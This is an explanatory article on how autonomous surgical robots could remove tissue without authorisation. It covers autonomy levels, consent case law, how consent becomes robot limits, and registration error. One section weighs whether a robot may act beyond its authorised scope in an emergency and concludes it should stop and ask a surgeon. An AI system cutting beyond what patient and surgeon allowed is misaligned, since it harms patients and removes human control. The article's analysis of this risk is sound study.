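# Autonomous surgical robots and unauthorised tissue removal: how it could happen, how it is prevented and who answers for it

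## What autonomous surgical robots do, and what counts as unauthorised removal

An autonomous surgical robot carries out some part of an operation without a person steering each movement. Existing robots mill bone to fit an implant or saw the ends of the thigh and shin bones for an artificial knee. In laboratories, robots also clip and cut the ducts of animal gallbladders. Engineers have worked towards such machines since the mid-1980s. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) lists their attractions: a robot does not tire or shake, and it could bring the same quality of work to places with few surgeons. But autonomy also makes a new kind of accident possible, in which the robot cuts or takes out tissue that nobody gave permission to remove. Searches up to late 2026 have found no documented case of an autonomous robot removing an organ without permission. The evidence on how it could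 happen comes from related cases: machines that already cut to a plan, experiments on animals, reports of faulty devices, and human surgeons who removed the wrong organ.

### Who moves the instrument

Most machines that hospitals call surgical robots are not autonomous. On the da Vinci system, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical, a surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera image and moves two hand controls. The instruments inside the patient repeat those movements on a smaller scale, so when the system works as designed, any wrong cut is the surgeon's. In *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, Gültekin, Karabük and Köse (2021) think "robot" is the wrong word for such a machine and prefer "motion repeater".

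A plan-executing robot drives the tool itself, following a plan that a surgeon has set or approved beforehand. ROBODOC, which mills cavities in bone, and AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, both work this way. With Mako, the surgeon holds the tool and the robot resists when it reaches a boundary. The plan usually starts from a scan, so the software must match the scan's coordinates to the body on the table, a step called registration. For ROBODOC, surgeons fix titanium pins in the leg before the scan so that the system can locate the same points in the scan and the leg. Bone keeps its shape, but a pin can loosen or a member of the team can touch the wrong landmark, and the robot will then cut an accurate shape in the wrong place. Yip and Das therefore overstate the reliability of this method when they say that on stiff bone a plan carries over "without fail and without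 loss of accuracy". Plans are harder to carry over to soft organs, which shift and stretch both before and during the operation. This is largely why plan-executing robots began with bones.

The newest machines, all experimental where cutting is concerned, run on a learned policy: a trained model that turns camera images and instrument positions into the robot's next movements. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) gives the usual formal statement,

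$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, x_t)$

where $o_t$ is what the camera shows at time $t$, $x_t$ is the robot's own position, $a_t$ is the next action, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. In surgery researchers mostly set those numbers by imitation learning. They record people performing a task, then tune the model until its output for a given view comes close to what the person did in that view. Nobody draws a line on a scan. Nor does any term in the formula stand for the patient's consent, so permission has to come from outside the policy, through the task that people give it or through limits that they build around it.

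The hardware alone does not show whether a surgical robot is autonomous. Yip and Das point out that the da Vinci arms could move by themselves and only lack approval to do so, and laboratories already use a research version of the same robot to cut artificial tissue automatically.

### Levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of the deciding and acting it does without a person. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the usual scale for medical robots, which has six levels and follows the precedent of grading self-driving cars.

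| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands, scaled motion included |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control; the robot guides or restrains the movement |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a defined task, such as a row of stitches, then watches and intervenes if needed |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The system generates strategies; a person selects or approves one, and the robot performs it without close oversight |
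| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, like a surgeon in training |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no person needed |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for unauthorised cutting. Up to level 1, the surgeon controls the tool continuously, so a wrong cut normally requires a wrong hand movement. From level 2 upwards, control is discrete, meaning the surgeon gives an order and can then only watch the robot, correct it or stop it. In 2017, Yang and colleagues placed some existing devices at level 3 and described level 5 as science fiction.

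The scale is imprecise. Yang and colleagues give stitching by the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research machine that joins pieces of bowel, as an example of level 2. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) puts the same robot at level 3 because it plans its own stitches and needs only a person's approval. The paper's table of milestones also lists the da Vinci at level 0 for its approval in 2000 and level 2 for tongue operations in 2005, although a surgeon moved the instruments in both cases. The levels also do not account for the tool, so a level 2 robot with a saw can do more damage in a second than a level 3 robot with a needle.

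It is often useful to distinguish surgical robots by who decides whether to operate, how to operate and where to cut. So far, people have always decided whether to operate. With a da Vinci, the surgeon also decides how to operate and where to cut, movement by movement. A plan-executing robot receives a plan of where to cut, which a surgeon can inspect before the first cut. With a learned policy, people still choose the operation, but the software uses the current image to work out where each instrument goes, so there is no complete plan of the cut for anyone to approve in advance.

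### Removing a gallbladder

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main channel from the liver. Below that junction, the channel is called the common bile duct and carries bile to the intestine. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. In the usual keyhole operation, the surgeon lifts the gallbladder, clears away fat and connective tissue until the cystic duct and cystic artery are plainly visible, puts clips on each, and cuts each between its clips. The surgeon then separates the gallbladder from the liver and removes it through a small opening. People live well without a gallbladder, but cutting through the common bile duct is a grave injury that commonly needs major repair. This duct runs close to the cystic duct and can look much like it, particularly when inflammation has thickened the tissue or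 when pulling on the gallbladder brings the two into line. Mistaking one structure for another is called misidentification, and a single instance during this operation can lead to the common bile duct being cut.

Surgical robots often separate tissue with heat. In electrosurgery, a high-frequency current passes from the instrument into the tissue and heats it enough to cut it or seal small vessels. The heat spreads some way beyond the tip, so the instrument can destroy tissue even where the tip is not allowed to go. A burn to a duct may become apparent only days later.

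### When a removal is unauthorised

Unauthorised removal means cutting or removing tissue outside what the patient consented to and the responsible surgeon approved. The law makes an exception for certain emergencies, such as when a surgeon has to act at once to save an unconscious patient. The authorised scope is what the patient and surgeon have both allowed, and it specifies the patient, the procedure, the structure, the region, the action and the conditions. In a gallbladder operation, for example, the robot might be authorised to clip and cut a particular patient's cystic duct and cystic artery close to the gallbladder, after the surgeon has confirmed both. The definition does not depend on motive, so it includes cases where a worn joint, a poor registration or a misread image causes the robot to cut outside that scope.

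A complication is harm that can follow from a permitted act even when the team performs the act as approved, and the patient is normally told of the risk beforehand. Unauthorised removal can take four forms, and the boundary between it and a complication is different in each.

**Cutting the wrong structure** is the form of unauthorised removal that is hardest to distinguish from a complication. An example is a robot cutting the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct during gallbladder removal. Consent forms for this operation commonly list bile duct injury as a risk, and hospitals may count it as a complication. But a patient who accepts the risk of an accident has not authorised cutting the common bile duct, so the cut is unauthorised however the hospital classifies it. Whether anyone is to blame is a separate question. If the robot correctly cuts the cystic duct but a clip later slips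 and bile leaks into the abdomen, the patient has suffered a complication of an authorised act.

A robot can operate on the right structure but remove too much tissue, as when a knee robot saws past the planned surface or a robot freeing the gallbladder takes a slice of liver with it. No cut is perfectly exact, so an approved boundary needs a tolerance. Bleeding from the liver where the gallbladder was attached is a complication if the instrument stayed within the tolerance, but the result of an unauthorised removal if it went deeper.

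A removal can be unauthorised because the robot makes a permitted cut before it has the required approval. Suppose the surgeon has to confirm the anatomy before the robot cuts, and the robot cuts the correct duct in the correct place ten seconds before the confirmation. The patient may come to no harm, so the term "complication" does not cover this case. The tissue looks the same as it would after an approved cut, and only a record of the times of the cut and the confirmation would show that the cut came first.

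**The right plan on the wrong patient.** The team loads a plan that a surgeon drew up for somebody else. If the robot follows it exactly, checking its movements against the plan would find nothing wrong. Any resulting harm cannot be a complication of a permitted act, since nobody permitted that act on that patient. This holds even if the patient had agreed to the same type of operation, because the bone cuts were approved for another person's knee.

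### What incident reports leave open

Manufacturers and hospitals in many countries must send the regulator an adverse event report when a medical device may have malfunctioned or harmed someone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE, which is the source of much of what outsiders know about failures of surgical robots. These reports are allegations, because the sender may not know the cause of the event and the regulator's acceptance of a report does not establish one.

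The reports also can't be used to calculate rates, because the database doesn't record how many operations were performed in which an event could have occurred. Twenty reports could come from a thousand procedures or from a million. The number of events is also unreliable. Staff may fail to notice a fault or to suspect the device, the hospital and the manufacturer may both report the same event, and a lawsuit or newspaper story can prompt many reports about old cases. Reports may therefore rise because the machine is worse, because it is used more often or because people are reporting more diligently.

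Some unauthorised removals would probably never enter such a database. A premature cut that does no harm gives nobody a reason to write, and a hospital may record an operation on the wrong patient as its own mistake and leave the robot out of it. The lack of a documented case is thus weak evidence that the safeguards work. A more ordinary explanation is that robots able to choose where to cut have hardly been near a patient. (The confession of a surgical robot that it removed a liver without permission, which appeared in an online forum in July 2025, is satire.)

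### The state of use in late 2026

Surgeon-controlled machines dominate in hospitals. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, writes that the latest da Vinci has force feedback and far more computing power, but the surgeon still controls its camera and instruments. Plan-executing robots are less common but long established, chiefly in bone surgery. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues date the first use of ROBODOC on human patients to 1992. They write that TSolution One, a robot that carves bone for hip and knee replacements, cannot tell one type of tissue from another and simply makes the planned cuts.

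A human trial of a robot that saws bone by itself has begun. MedTech Dive reported the first operation, a knee replacement in Ahmedabad, India, with a robot from the US company Monogram Technologies. According to BONEZONE's *Monogram Marks First Autonomous Saw-Based Robotic Knee Replacement*, the Indian regulator gave approval in April 2025 for a study of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. Zimmer Biomet (2026), Monogram's new owner, says that the FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version in March 2025 and that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous" one is still in trials. According to Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*, CT scans help to plan the cuts in advance, boundaries protect the joint's soft tissue, and a foot pedal operates the cutting. A robot that executes a plan in this way is at level 2 or perhaps 3 on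 the scale of Yang and colleagues, far below what they call "full autonomy". In November, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", a broader vision for future products in which robots would execute defined tasks under a surgeon's oversight.

Image-recognition software is meanwhile being used in operations on people, though it does not control the cutting. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* reports that surgeons used a robot from Horizon Surgical Systems to remove clouded lenses from ten patients, with no adverse events. According to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, the system identifies eye tissues in live images to guide its arms, and its makers are moving towards more automation.

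*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons used a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs with ordinary keyhole instruments. The surgeons controlled it throughout from a console with a headset, hand controls and a foot pedal, so it was no more autonomous than a da Vinci, although pictures of it at the operating table are easy to misread. It was also less accurate than clinical robots. The tip of the instrument strayed about 1.3 mm from a straight line, but 10.4 mm from a circle 80 mm across, compared with roughly 1 mm for clinical robots. Ten millimetres is more than the usual width of the common bile duct. A surgeon who sees the tip drifting can correct it, but a program that relied on the robot's own estimate of the tip's position would not detect the error.

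Learned policies that cut have so far worked only on animals and animal tissue. SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University, completed its gallbladder procedure on eight pig organs outside the body. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot sharing control with people removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. Quast, in a patent firm's article called *No Hands on Deck*, relays reports that the Chinese company MedBot had a robot remove a live pig's gallbladder in December 2025 and that it completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt, but no peer-reviewed paper had appeared when she wrote. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology*, which also found that the more advanced demonstrations on soft tissue were limited to animals and organs outside the body. No published account describes a learned policy cutting tissue in a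 human patient, though a small or unannounced trial could have gone unnoticed.

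## From the patient's consent to the robot's limits

In a hospital, unlike in animal experiments, every cut needs the patient's permission, and people have to turn that permission into limits for the robot. The law of consent, which courts developed for human surgeons, is still the best guide to what those limits should be.

### Battery and negligence

In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, a patient can sue over an operation on two main grounds, battery and negligence. Battery is intentional touching without consent. Negligence is carelessness that causes harm, and in medicine it covers both poor treatment and failure to warn of risks. A patient who sues for battery does not have to show that the surgeon was careless or that the operation did any damage.

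The difference matters most when a doctor treats someone well but without permission, as in the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). An unconscious woman arrived at a hospital after a car crash, carrying a signed card that refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. Dr Shulman knew of the card and gave her blood anyway. The trial judge found that he had acted competently and might well have saved her life, but still awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the appeal court agreed. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who skilfully removes a patient's gallbladder without her consent has committed battery even if she feels better afterwards, although she would have little to sue for in negligence.

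In Chester v Afshar (2004), an English case, by contrast, the patient had agreed to a back operation and the surgeon performed it with care, but he had not warned her of a small risk of nerve damage, which then occurred. He was liable in negligence. Canadian courts separate battery from negligence in much the same way. In Reibl v. Hughes (1980), quoted by the Canadian law firm Wagners, the Supreme Court confined battery to treatment without any consent or beyond the consent given, so a poor explanation of the risks is a matter for negligence. In Malette, the Ontario Court of Appeal wrote that a doctor who explains too little is also liable in battery, but that remark is hard to reconcile with Reibl and the decision did not depend on it.

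Robots complicate battery's requirement that the touching be intentional. If a surgeon orders a robot to remove an organ that the patient has not agreed to lose, the surgeon intends the removal and the robot is only the instrument. If the robot misidentifies the common bile duct as the cystic duct and cuts it, nobody intended that cut, and a claim for negligence or for a defective product looks more natural. Unauthorised removal is therefore a wider category than battery. A plan loaded for the wrong patient lies somewhere in between, because the surgeon intends the robot to cut this person but wrongly believes that the person has consented. That mistake may be no defence. In F v West Berkshire Health Authority (House of Lords, 1989), Lord Goff's examples of touching that can be unlawful without being hostile included surgery by someone who wrongly believes that the patient has consented.

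### Where necessity ends

In *Mohr v. Williams*, the best-known case on the scope of consent, a surgeon knowingly operated on an ear that the patient had not agreed to have treated. The Minnesota Supreme Court decided the case in 1905. According to Judge Brown's opinion, the patient had agreed to have a growth and some diseased small bones removed from her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time, found it in a worse state and operated on that one instead. Her family doctor, who was there at her request, did not object. The surgeon operated skilfully, but the patient claimed that the operation had greatly impaired her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50.

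Brown held that a patient authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Good intentions and good technique did not make the operation lawful. The surgeon also could not rely on the family doctor's silence, because nothing showed that the patient had authorised her doctor to agree to a change. Brown did allow a surgeon to extend an operation after finding an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health if left alone. A jury had to decide whether the left ear was such an emergency. The court also upheld an order for a new trial because the damages were excessive, and Brown wrote that the sum should reflect the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith.

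In Marshall v. Curry (Nova Scotia, 1933), a patient sued a surgeon who had removed his left testicle without his consent during a hernia repair. According to *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, a short online summary, the surgeon found that the testicle was severely damaged and that he could not treat the hernia without removing it. The court dismissed the claim because neither man had anticipated the condition and the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life.

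In Murray v. McMurchy (British Columbia, 1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean section found fibroids (benign growths) in the patient's womb and sterilised her because they could make another pregnancy dangerous. According to Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy*, the fibroids were a possible future risk and did not need treatment that day. The patient's husband had signed a general consent form, but the court held that his signature did not authorise the sterilisation and awarded the patient $3,000.

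All three surgeons had a medical reason for what they did. Marshall and Murray differ in how much harm waiting would have done. In Marshall, the damaged testicle obstructed an operation already under way and threatened the patient's health. In Murray, the woman with fibroids could have woken up, heard about the risk and decided for herself whether to have more children. Sterilising her at once was convenient because it saved a second operation. An operation is legally necessary only if waiting for the patient's answer would put the patient in serious danger.

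Some courts have drawn the line elsewhere. In *Bennan v. Parsonnet* (1912), a New Jersey case, a surgeon who was due to repair one hernia found a more serious one and repaired that instead. A jury awarded the patient $1,000, but Judge Garrison set the verdict aside, reasoning that a patient's chosen surgeon may act on the patient's behalf while the patient is unconscious. *Bennan* is hard to reconcile with *Murray*, because a hernia that might one day strangulate seems similar to a fibroid that might complicate a future pregnancy. In Michigan, by contrast, *Franklyn v. Peabody* (1930) went against a surgeon who had taken a little skin from a patient's thigh to repair the stiff finger she wanted treated.

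Modern law is closer to Murray. In Malette, the Ontario Court of Appeal adopted three conditions from a standard American textbook. The patient must be unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her can be available. Waiting for valid consent must risk death or serious injury. A reasonable person must be likely to consent, and so must this patient. A refusal that the doctor knows about defeats the exception even if the other conditions are met, which is why Dr Shulman lost. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone deciding for an incapable patient to consider whether and when she will regain the ability to decide. A patient under anaesthetic will normally regain it within hours.

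### How permission reaches the robot

Suppose a patient agrees to have her gallbladder removed, and a robot controlled by a learned policy will do part of the cutting. Her permission has to pass through at least five steps before it affects the instrument: the consent form, the surgeon's plan, the structures marked on the images, the limits loaded into the robot and the surgeon's approval during the operation. Some information can be lost at each step.

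The consent form records the conversation only as the name of an operation, a list of risks and a signature. If the patient said she would accept a scar but never a blood transfusion, that may be only in the notes, or not written down at all. Forms often include a general phrase about further necessary procedures, but after Murray, nobody should read it as permission for whatever the surgeon later thinks advisable.

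The surgeon then turns the name of the operation into steps. Because this plan lists things to do, it can easily leave out what the patient refused and her reasons for having the operation. It also assumes typical anatomy. The surgeon plans to cut one duct and one artery, but some people have a second cystic artery or an extra small duct, which may become visible only during the operation.

Next, a person or a program marks structures on the camera image, and any doubt about what they are gets lost. A surgeon might think "that is probably the cystic duct, but I want to see more of it", while the software stores a coloured area with a sharp edge and the label "cystic duct". Some programs attach a probability to each label, but that number reflects the program's confidence and doesn't record what the surgeon was unsure about. The system treats unlabelled tissue as background.

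The limits in the robot's controller are mostly coordinates, speeds and permitted tools. A controller can keep an instrument out of a forbidden region, but the region is a volume of space, and pulling on the gallbladder may move the duct out of it. The controller also cannot identify the patient unless the team has built in a check.

During the operation, while the patient is asleep and unable to correct a mistake, the surgeon presses a button or a pedal to approve the next step. The system records only the approval and its time. Afterwards, nobody can tell from this record whether the surgeon meant "yes, that is the right duct" or only "yes, carry on".

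Those who act after the patient consents can narrow her permission but cannot add to it. The surgeon may forbid something the patient allowed, but pressing a button cannot authorise something she did not allow. Similarly, in Mohr, the family doctor's silence gave the surgeon no new authority.

### An authorised scope for removing a gallbladder

To reduce these losses, the surgeon could write the authorised scope out in full before the operation and carry the same document through all five links. For a patient with gallstones it might look like this:

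| Element | What the patient and surgeon allow |
|---|---|
| Patient | This patient only, after the team has matched her wristband to the consent form and to the plan in the robot |
| Procedure | Keyhole removal of the gallbladder because of gallstones |
| Structure | The gallbladder, the cystic duct and the cystic artery |
| Region | For clips and cuts, the gallbladder side of a line that the surgeon draws on the live image; for freeing the gallbladder, the layer between it and the liver, within a stated tolerance |
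| Action | Clip the duct and artery, cut each between its clips, free the gallbladder; no heat within a stated distance of the common bile duct |
| Condition | The surgeon has confirmed both structures on the current image; the confirmation lapses if the tissue shifts or the view is lost; the robot stops at anything unexpected |

Suppose the robot lifts the gallbladder and the camera shows a firm, pale lump on the liver beside it. The liver is not a listed structure and taking a sample is not a listed action, so the robot has to stop. The surgeon has little more freedom than the robot. Under the conditions in Malette, the surgeon should leave the lump in place, because it has probably been growing for months and the patient can discuss it tomorrow. The lump may turn out to be cancer, though, and a surgeon could argue from Brown's wording in Mohr that leaving it would endanger the patient's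 life. Even a small sample needs consent, which the surgeon could have asked for beforehand.

A lump in the gallbladder wall is a harder case because every remaining cut is still on the list, so a robot that checked only structures and actions would carry on. If the lump is cancer, tearing the gallbladder could spread it, and the right treatment may be a larger operation that also removes part of the liver. The surgeon needs to stop and reconsider, and the patient has not agreed to the larger operation. Only the last condition in the table covers this case, and it is the hardest to put into software because a model trained to find ducts and arteries may have no category for a lump.

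### May a robot use the emergency exception?

Unlike a lump, a torn artery needs immediate treatment. It is unsettled whether a robot may act outside its authorised scope in such an emergency or must always stop and ask, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

Those who would let the robot act can argue that waiting is dangerous. The patient loses blood while a surgeon who has been watching a screen works out what has happened, and a robot that freezes beside an open artery does not make her safer. The legal reasoning does not obviously exclude machines either. The Ontario Court of Appeal based the exception on what the patient, as a reasonable person, would want, and she would presumably want the bleeding to stop, whoever or whatever stops it. The exception also isn't limited to surgeons. In the House of Lords, Lord Griffiths agreed that the law protects those who care for people unable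 to consent, including nurses. Supporters can also appeal to intuition. In *Malette v. Shulman*, a comment in the McGill Law Journal, Siebrasse objected to making a doctor pay $20,000 for in effect saving a life. A rule that made a robot stand by while a patient bled to death would offend the same intuition.

The opposing case is that the exception requires somebody to judge that delay would seriously harm this patient, that she would probably agree and that she has not refused. The decisive evidence in Malette was a card in a purse, and a policy that works from camera images cannot take account of such a card unless a person has entered the refusal into the system. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, warn that when a patient's vital signs change suddenly, an algorithm may be less reliable than a human's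 judgement of that particular patient. They give reasons for this worry but no measurements. Garrison's argument in Bennan also counts against the robot, since the patient chose a surgeon to act for him while he was unconscious and made no such choice about a machine. Waking a patient to ask her also takes a long time, whereas asking a surgeon beside the table may take seconds.

Much of this dispute disappears if the emergency is foreseeable. Engineers can program a response only to an emergency they have thought of, and the surgeon can describe any such emergency to the patient beforehand. Marshall, by contrast, was about a condition that nobody had anticipated. The authorised scope can include pressing on or clamping a bleeding vessel under a stated condition, so the robot needs no exception. Removing an organ is irreversible and will rarely be so urgent that there is no time for a surgeon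 to decide. For removals outside the scope, then, the better rule is that the robot stops cutting, keeps any bleeding under control and asks a surgeon. The rule would be harder to defend if nobody could answer, for instance because the connection to a distant surgeon had failed, which is a reason to have a second surgeon in the room, at least until someone has shown that a robot can make such a decision well.

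### Telling patients how autonomous the robot is

A surgeon asking for consent to clamp a bleeding vessel has to explain that a robot may do the clamping. Pai, Jeyaraman and colleagues (2023), in *In the Hands of a Robot*, consider consent to the use of a robot mandatory. They want surgeons to disclose the exact steps in which the robot assists and the small risk that it malfunctions. They also write that patients very commonly imagine a fully automated machine working without a surgeon. Before a da Vinci operation, the surgeon therefore has to explain that the robot is less autonomous than patients often think.

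Chappell and Teven discuss an invented patient who worries that a machine will perform parts of her operation. They say the surgeon must tell her when the automated parts occur, what the surgeon does meanwhile, and that nobody can say exactly how the algorithm reaches its decisions. If she still prefers the conventional operation, the surgeon should respect that even when the evidence favours the robot, and refer her to a colleague if necessary. They add that true informed consent might be impossible for a procedure without a clinical record. That seems too strict, because people can validly consent to the first trial of a treatment if they understand that nobody yet knows how well it works.

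Doctors wrote these recommendations, but courts apply a more general test. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position, or this particular patient, would think significant. Brooke (2015), in *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, sees the ruling as a natural development of the patient's "right to know". Under that test, a surgeon should normally disclose that a robot will choose where to cut, since this affects which mistakes can happen and how quickly anyone can correct them. "Level 2" would mean nothing to most patients, so they need to hear which steps the robot performs, whether the surgeon can stop it in time and how often it has performed those steps on people.

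If the surgeon says nothing about the robot's autonomy, the patient's usual claim is in negligence, and she generally has to show that she was harmed and would have decided differently had she known. Her position is stronger if she told the surgeon not to use an autonomous robot. In *Chambers v. Nottebaum* (1957), a Florida court treated an operation against the patient's express instructions like one without consent, so a surgeon who ignores such an instruction risks a claim for battery. A patient who agreed to an operation by a named surgeon might also claim battery. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), where a different surgeon had operated, but no court seems to have decided whether a robot supervised by the named surgeon counts as somebody else.

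## Robots that cut to a surgeon's plan

If a robot's cutting plan matches what the patient agreed to, the main remaining danger is that the robot carries it out in the wrong place or on the wrong patient. Surgeons have used such robots for decades, so there is a safety record to examine. ROBODOC, Mako and AquaBeam divide the work between surgeon and machine differently.

### What the surgeon sets and what the machine does

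ROBODOC does the most on its own. Before a hip replacement, the surgeon chooses an implant on a computer and positions it inside a CT image of the thigh bone. The software works out a path for the cutter, and the surgeon checks it. In the operating theatre, the surgeon exposes the bone, completes the registration and starts the robot, which mills the cavity with nobody's hand on the tool. Yip and Das compare this to a factory machine milling a part from a digital drawing. The surgeon watches with a stop button within reach. The original system also clamped the thigh bone to the robot and halted the cutter if a sensor showed that the bone had moved. Its successor, TSolution One, works on the same principle.

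With Mako, the surgeon holds the tool. Planning again starts from a CT scan, but registration differs. *Surgical Technique for Complementing Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty in Middle-Aged Patients* describes how the surgeon pins trackers to the thigh and shin bones and touches the surface of the knee with a handheld probe. The software builds a map of the surface from those points and fits it to the scan. The surgeon can then move the saw or burr freely inside the planned volume. The robotic arm resists at the edge, and if the surgeon keeps pushing, the saw switches off. Releasing the trigger also stops it. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the tool, and attribute the arrangement to how much of the operation the FDA considered safe to hand over to a computer.

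AquaBeam operates on the prostate, a soft organ that surrounds the tube carrying urine out of the bladder and can squeeze it shut as men age. The surgeon passes an instrument with a nozzle up this tube and places an ultrasound probe in the rectum. On the live images, the surgeon draws the outline of the tissue to remove. The robot then follows this outline with a high-speed jet of salt water, which removes tissue without heat (Triantafyllou, Arseniou and colleagues, 2025, *Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH*). The jet runs while the surgeon holds down a foot pedal. According to *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia*, the cutting takes about four or five minutes, so the surgeon has little time to notice that something is wrong.

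### How a working machine removes the wrong tissue

A robot that is working properly can still cut the wrong tissue if someone gives it the wrong information, such as a plan for the wrong side of the body. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) reviews the reports on robotic hip replacement that the FDA received between 2017 and 2021. In four of them, the team had made the plan for the hip that was not due for surgery. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) describes a report in which someone had assigned a patient's scan to the opposite side. The team noticed a discrepancy at registration, before any cutting.

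Registration is quite a good check against this kind of mistake. A left thigh bone is roughly the mirror image of a right one, so rotating one won't make it match the other. A bone from another patient will usually fit badly too, because its size and shape are different. But registration compares only the scan with the bone. If the scan is right but the surgeon has drawn the cut 5 mm too deep, the bone will still match the scan and the robot will remove 5 mm too much. Somebody has to reread the plan to find that mistake.

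Software can help by checking the plan, but this check can also fail. The software in NAVIO/Cori, a handheld knee robot made by Smith & Nephew, should warn the surgeon if a planned cut would leave a notch in the front of the thigh bone, where a fracture could later start. Rowe and Rowe found 11 Australian reports from early 2025 that the warning had not appeared. In one case the surgeon made an aggressive cut and had to smooth the bone by hand. The other ten reports mention no such consequence. Seven of the 11 arrived on a single day, probably as a batch from the manufacturer.

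A bone can also move after a good registration. ROBODOC needs the bone to stay still, whereas Mako allows the leg to move because a camera follows the trackers and the software moves the boundary with them. This works only if each tracker stays fixed to its bone. If an assistant knocks a tracker, the software treats the tracker's movement as the bone's and shifts the boundary by the same amount. The surgeon can detect this by touching a reference mark on the bone with the probe and comparing its position with the one on the screen, but a check at the start of the operation won't detect a later knock.

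Soft tissue causes two problems. In bone surgery, the plan describes only the bone and implant, so a ligament or muscle can lie in the cutter's path even when the plan is correct, and the surgeon has to hold it aside. In prostate surgery, the target is soft and can move or change shape after the plan is made. AquaBeam reduces this problem because the surgeon draws the outline a few minutes before cutting, with the patient already in position. The prostate can still shift when someone moves the ultrasound probe, and its shape changes as the jet removes tissue, so the outline is most reliable at the start. A gallbladder would be much harder to remove by this method, because lifting it moves the cystic duct away from its position in any earlier image.

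### How far off a registered cut can be

Even careful registration leaves some error. When a system relies on pins or other markers, engineers can estimate the error at the point of the cut with a standard formula:

$\mathrm{TRE}^2 \approx \frac{\mathrm{FLE}^2}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{d_k^2}{f_k^2}\right)$

TRE, the target registration error, is the typical distance between where the software places a point in the body and where that point really is. FLE, the fiducial localisation error, is the typical error in locating a single marker, or fiducial. Both are root-mean-square values, which are averages that give large errors extra weight. $N$ is the number of markers. The index $k$ runs over three perpendicular axes through the centre of the group of markers. For each axis, $d_k$ is the distance from the axis to the point of the cut, and $f_k$ is the root-mean-square distance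 from the axis to the markers.

The first term in the brackets represents error in position, which shifts every point equally. The sum represents error in angle. If the software's estimate of the bone's angle is off by one degree, a point near the markers is barely misplaced, but a point far away is misplaced by a lot. The ratio $d/f$ is the cut's distance from the markers relative to how widely the surgeon has spread them.

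Suppose the surgeon uses four pins and the system locates each to within 1 mm, so FLE = 1 mm and $N$ = 4. If the cut is as far from each axis as the pins are ($d = f$), the sum is 3 and the bracket is 1 + 1 = 2. TRE² is 2/4 = 0.5, and TRE is about 0.7 mm. If the cut is three times as far from each axis ($d = 3f$), the bracket is 1 + 9 = 10, TRE² is 2.5, and TRE is about 1.6 mm, more than twice as large with the same pins and the same FLE.

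The effect on a patient depends on the cutting margin, which is the distance between the planned surface and tissue that the robot must not touch. The table gives the chance that a cut goes deeper than planned by more than a margin of 1 mm or 2 mm. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in every direction.

| Position of the cut | TRE | More than 1 mm too deep | More than 2 mm too deep |
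|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the pins ($d = 0$) | 0.5 mm | about 1 in 3,800 | negligible |
| As far out as the pins ($d = f$) | 0.7 mm | about 1 in 140 | about 1 in 2 million |
| Three times as far out ($d = 3f$) | 1.6 mm | about 1 in 7 | about 1 in 70 |

A 2 mm margin is therefore ample in the second row but inadequate in the third. Reducing the error in the third row to 0.7 mm by adding pins would take 20 pins instead of four. It would be far more practical to spread the four pins more widely or place them nearer the cut.

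The formula covers only random errors in locating the markers on a rigid body. It does not account for loose pins or wrong landmarks, and it does not apply to a prostate, which is not rigid. A close fit at the pins also does not guarantee a close fit at the cut. If all four pins sat on one bracket and the bracket slipped after the scan, the pins would still match the scan exactly, even though the bone had moved relative to them. The numbers are only a rough guide for Mako, which fits a whole surface instead of a few pins, but the displacement caused by an error in angle still grows with distance.

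### ROBODOC's mixed results

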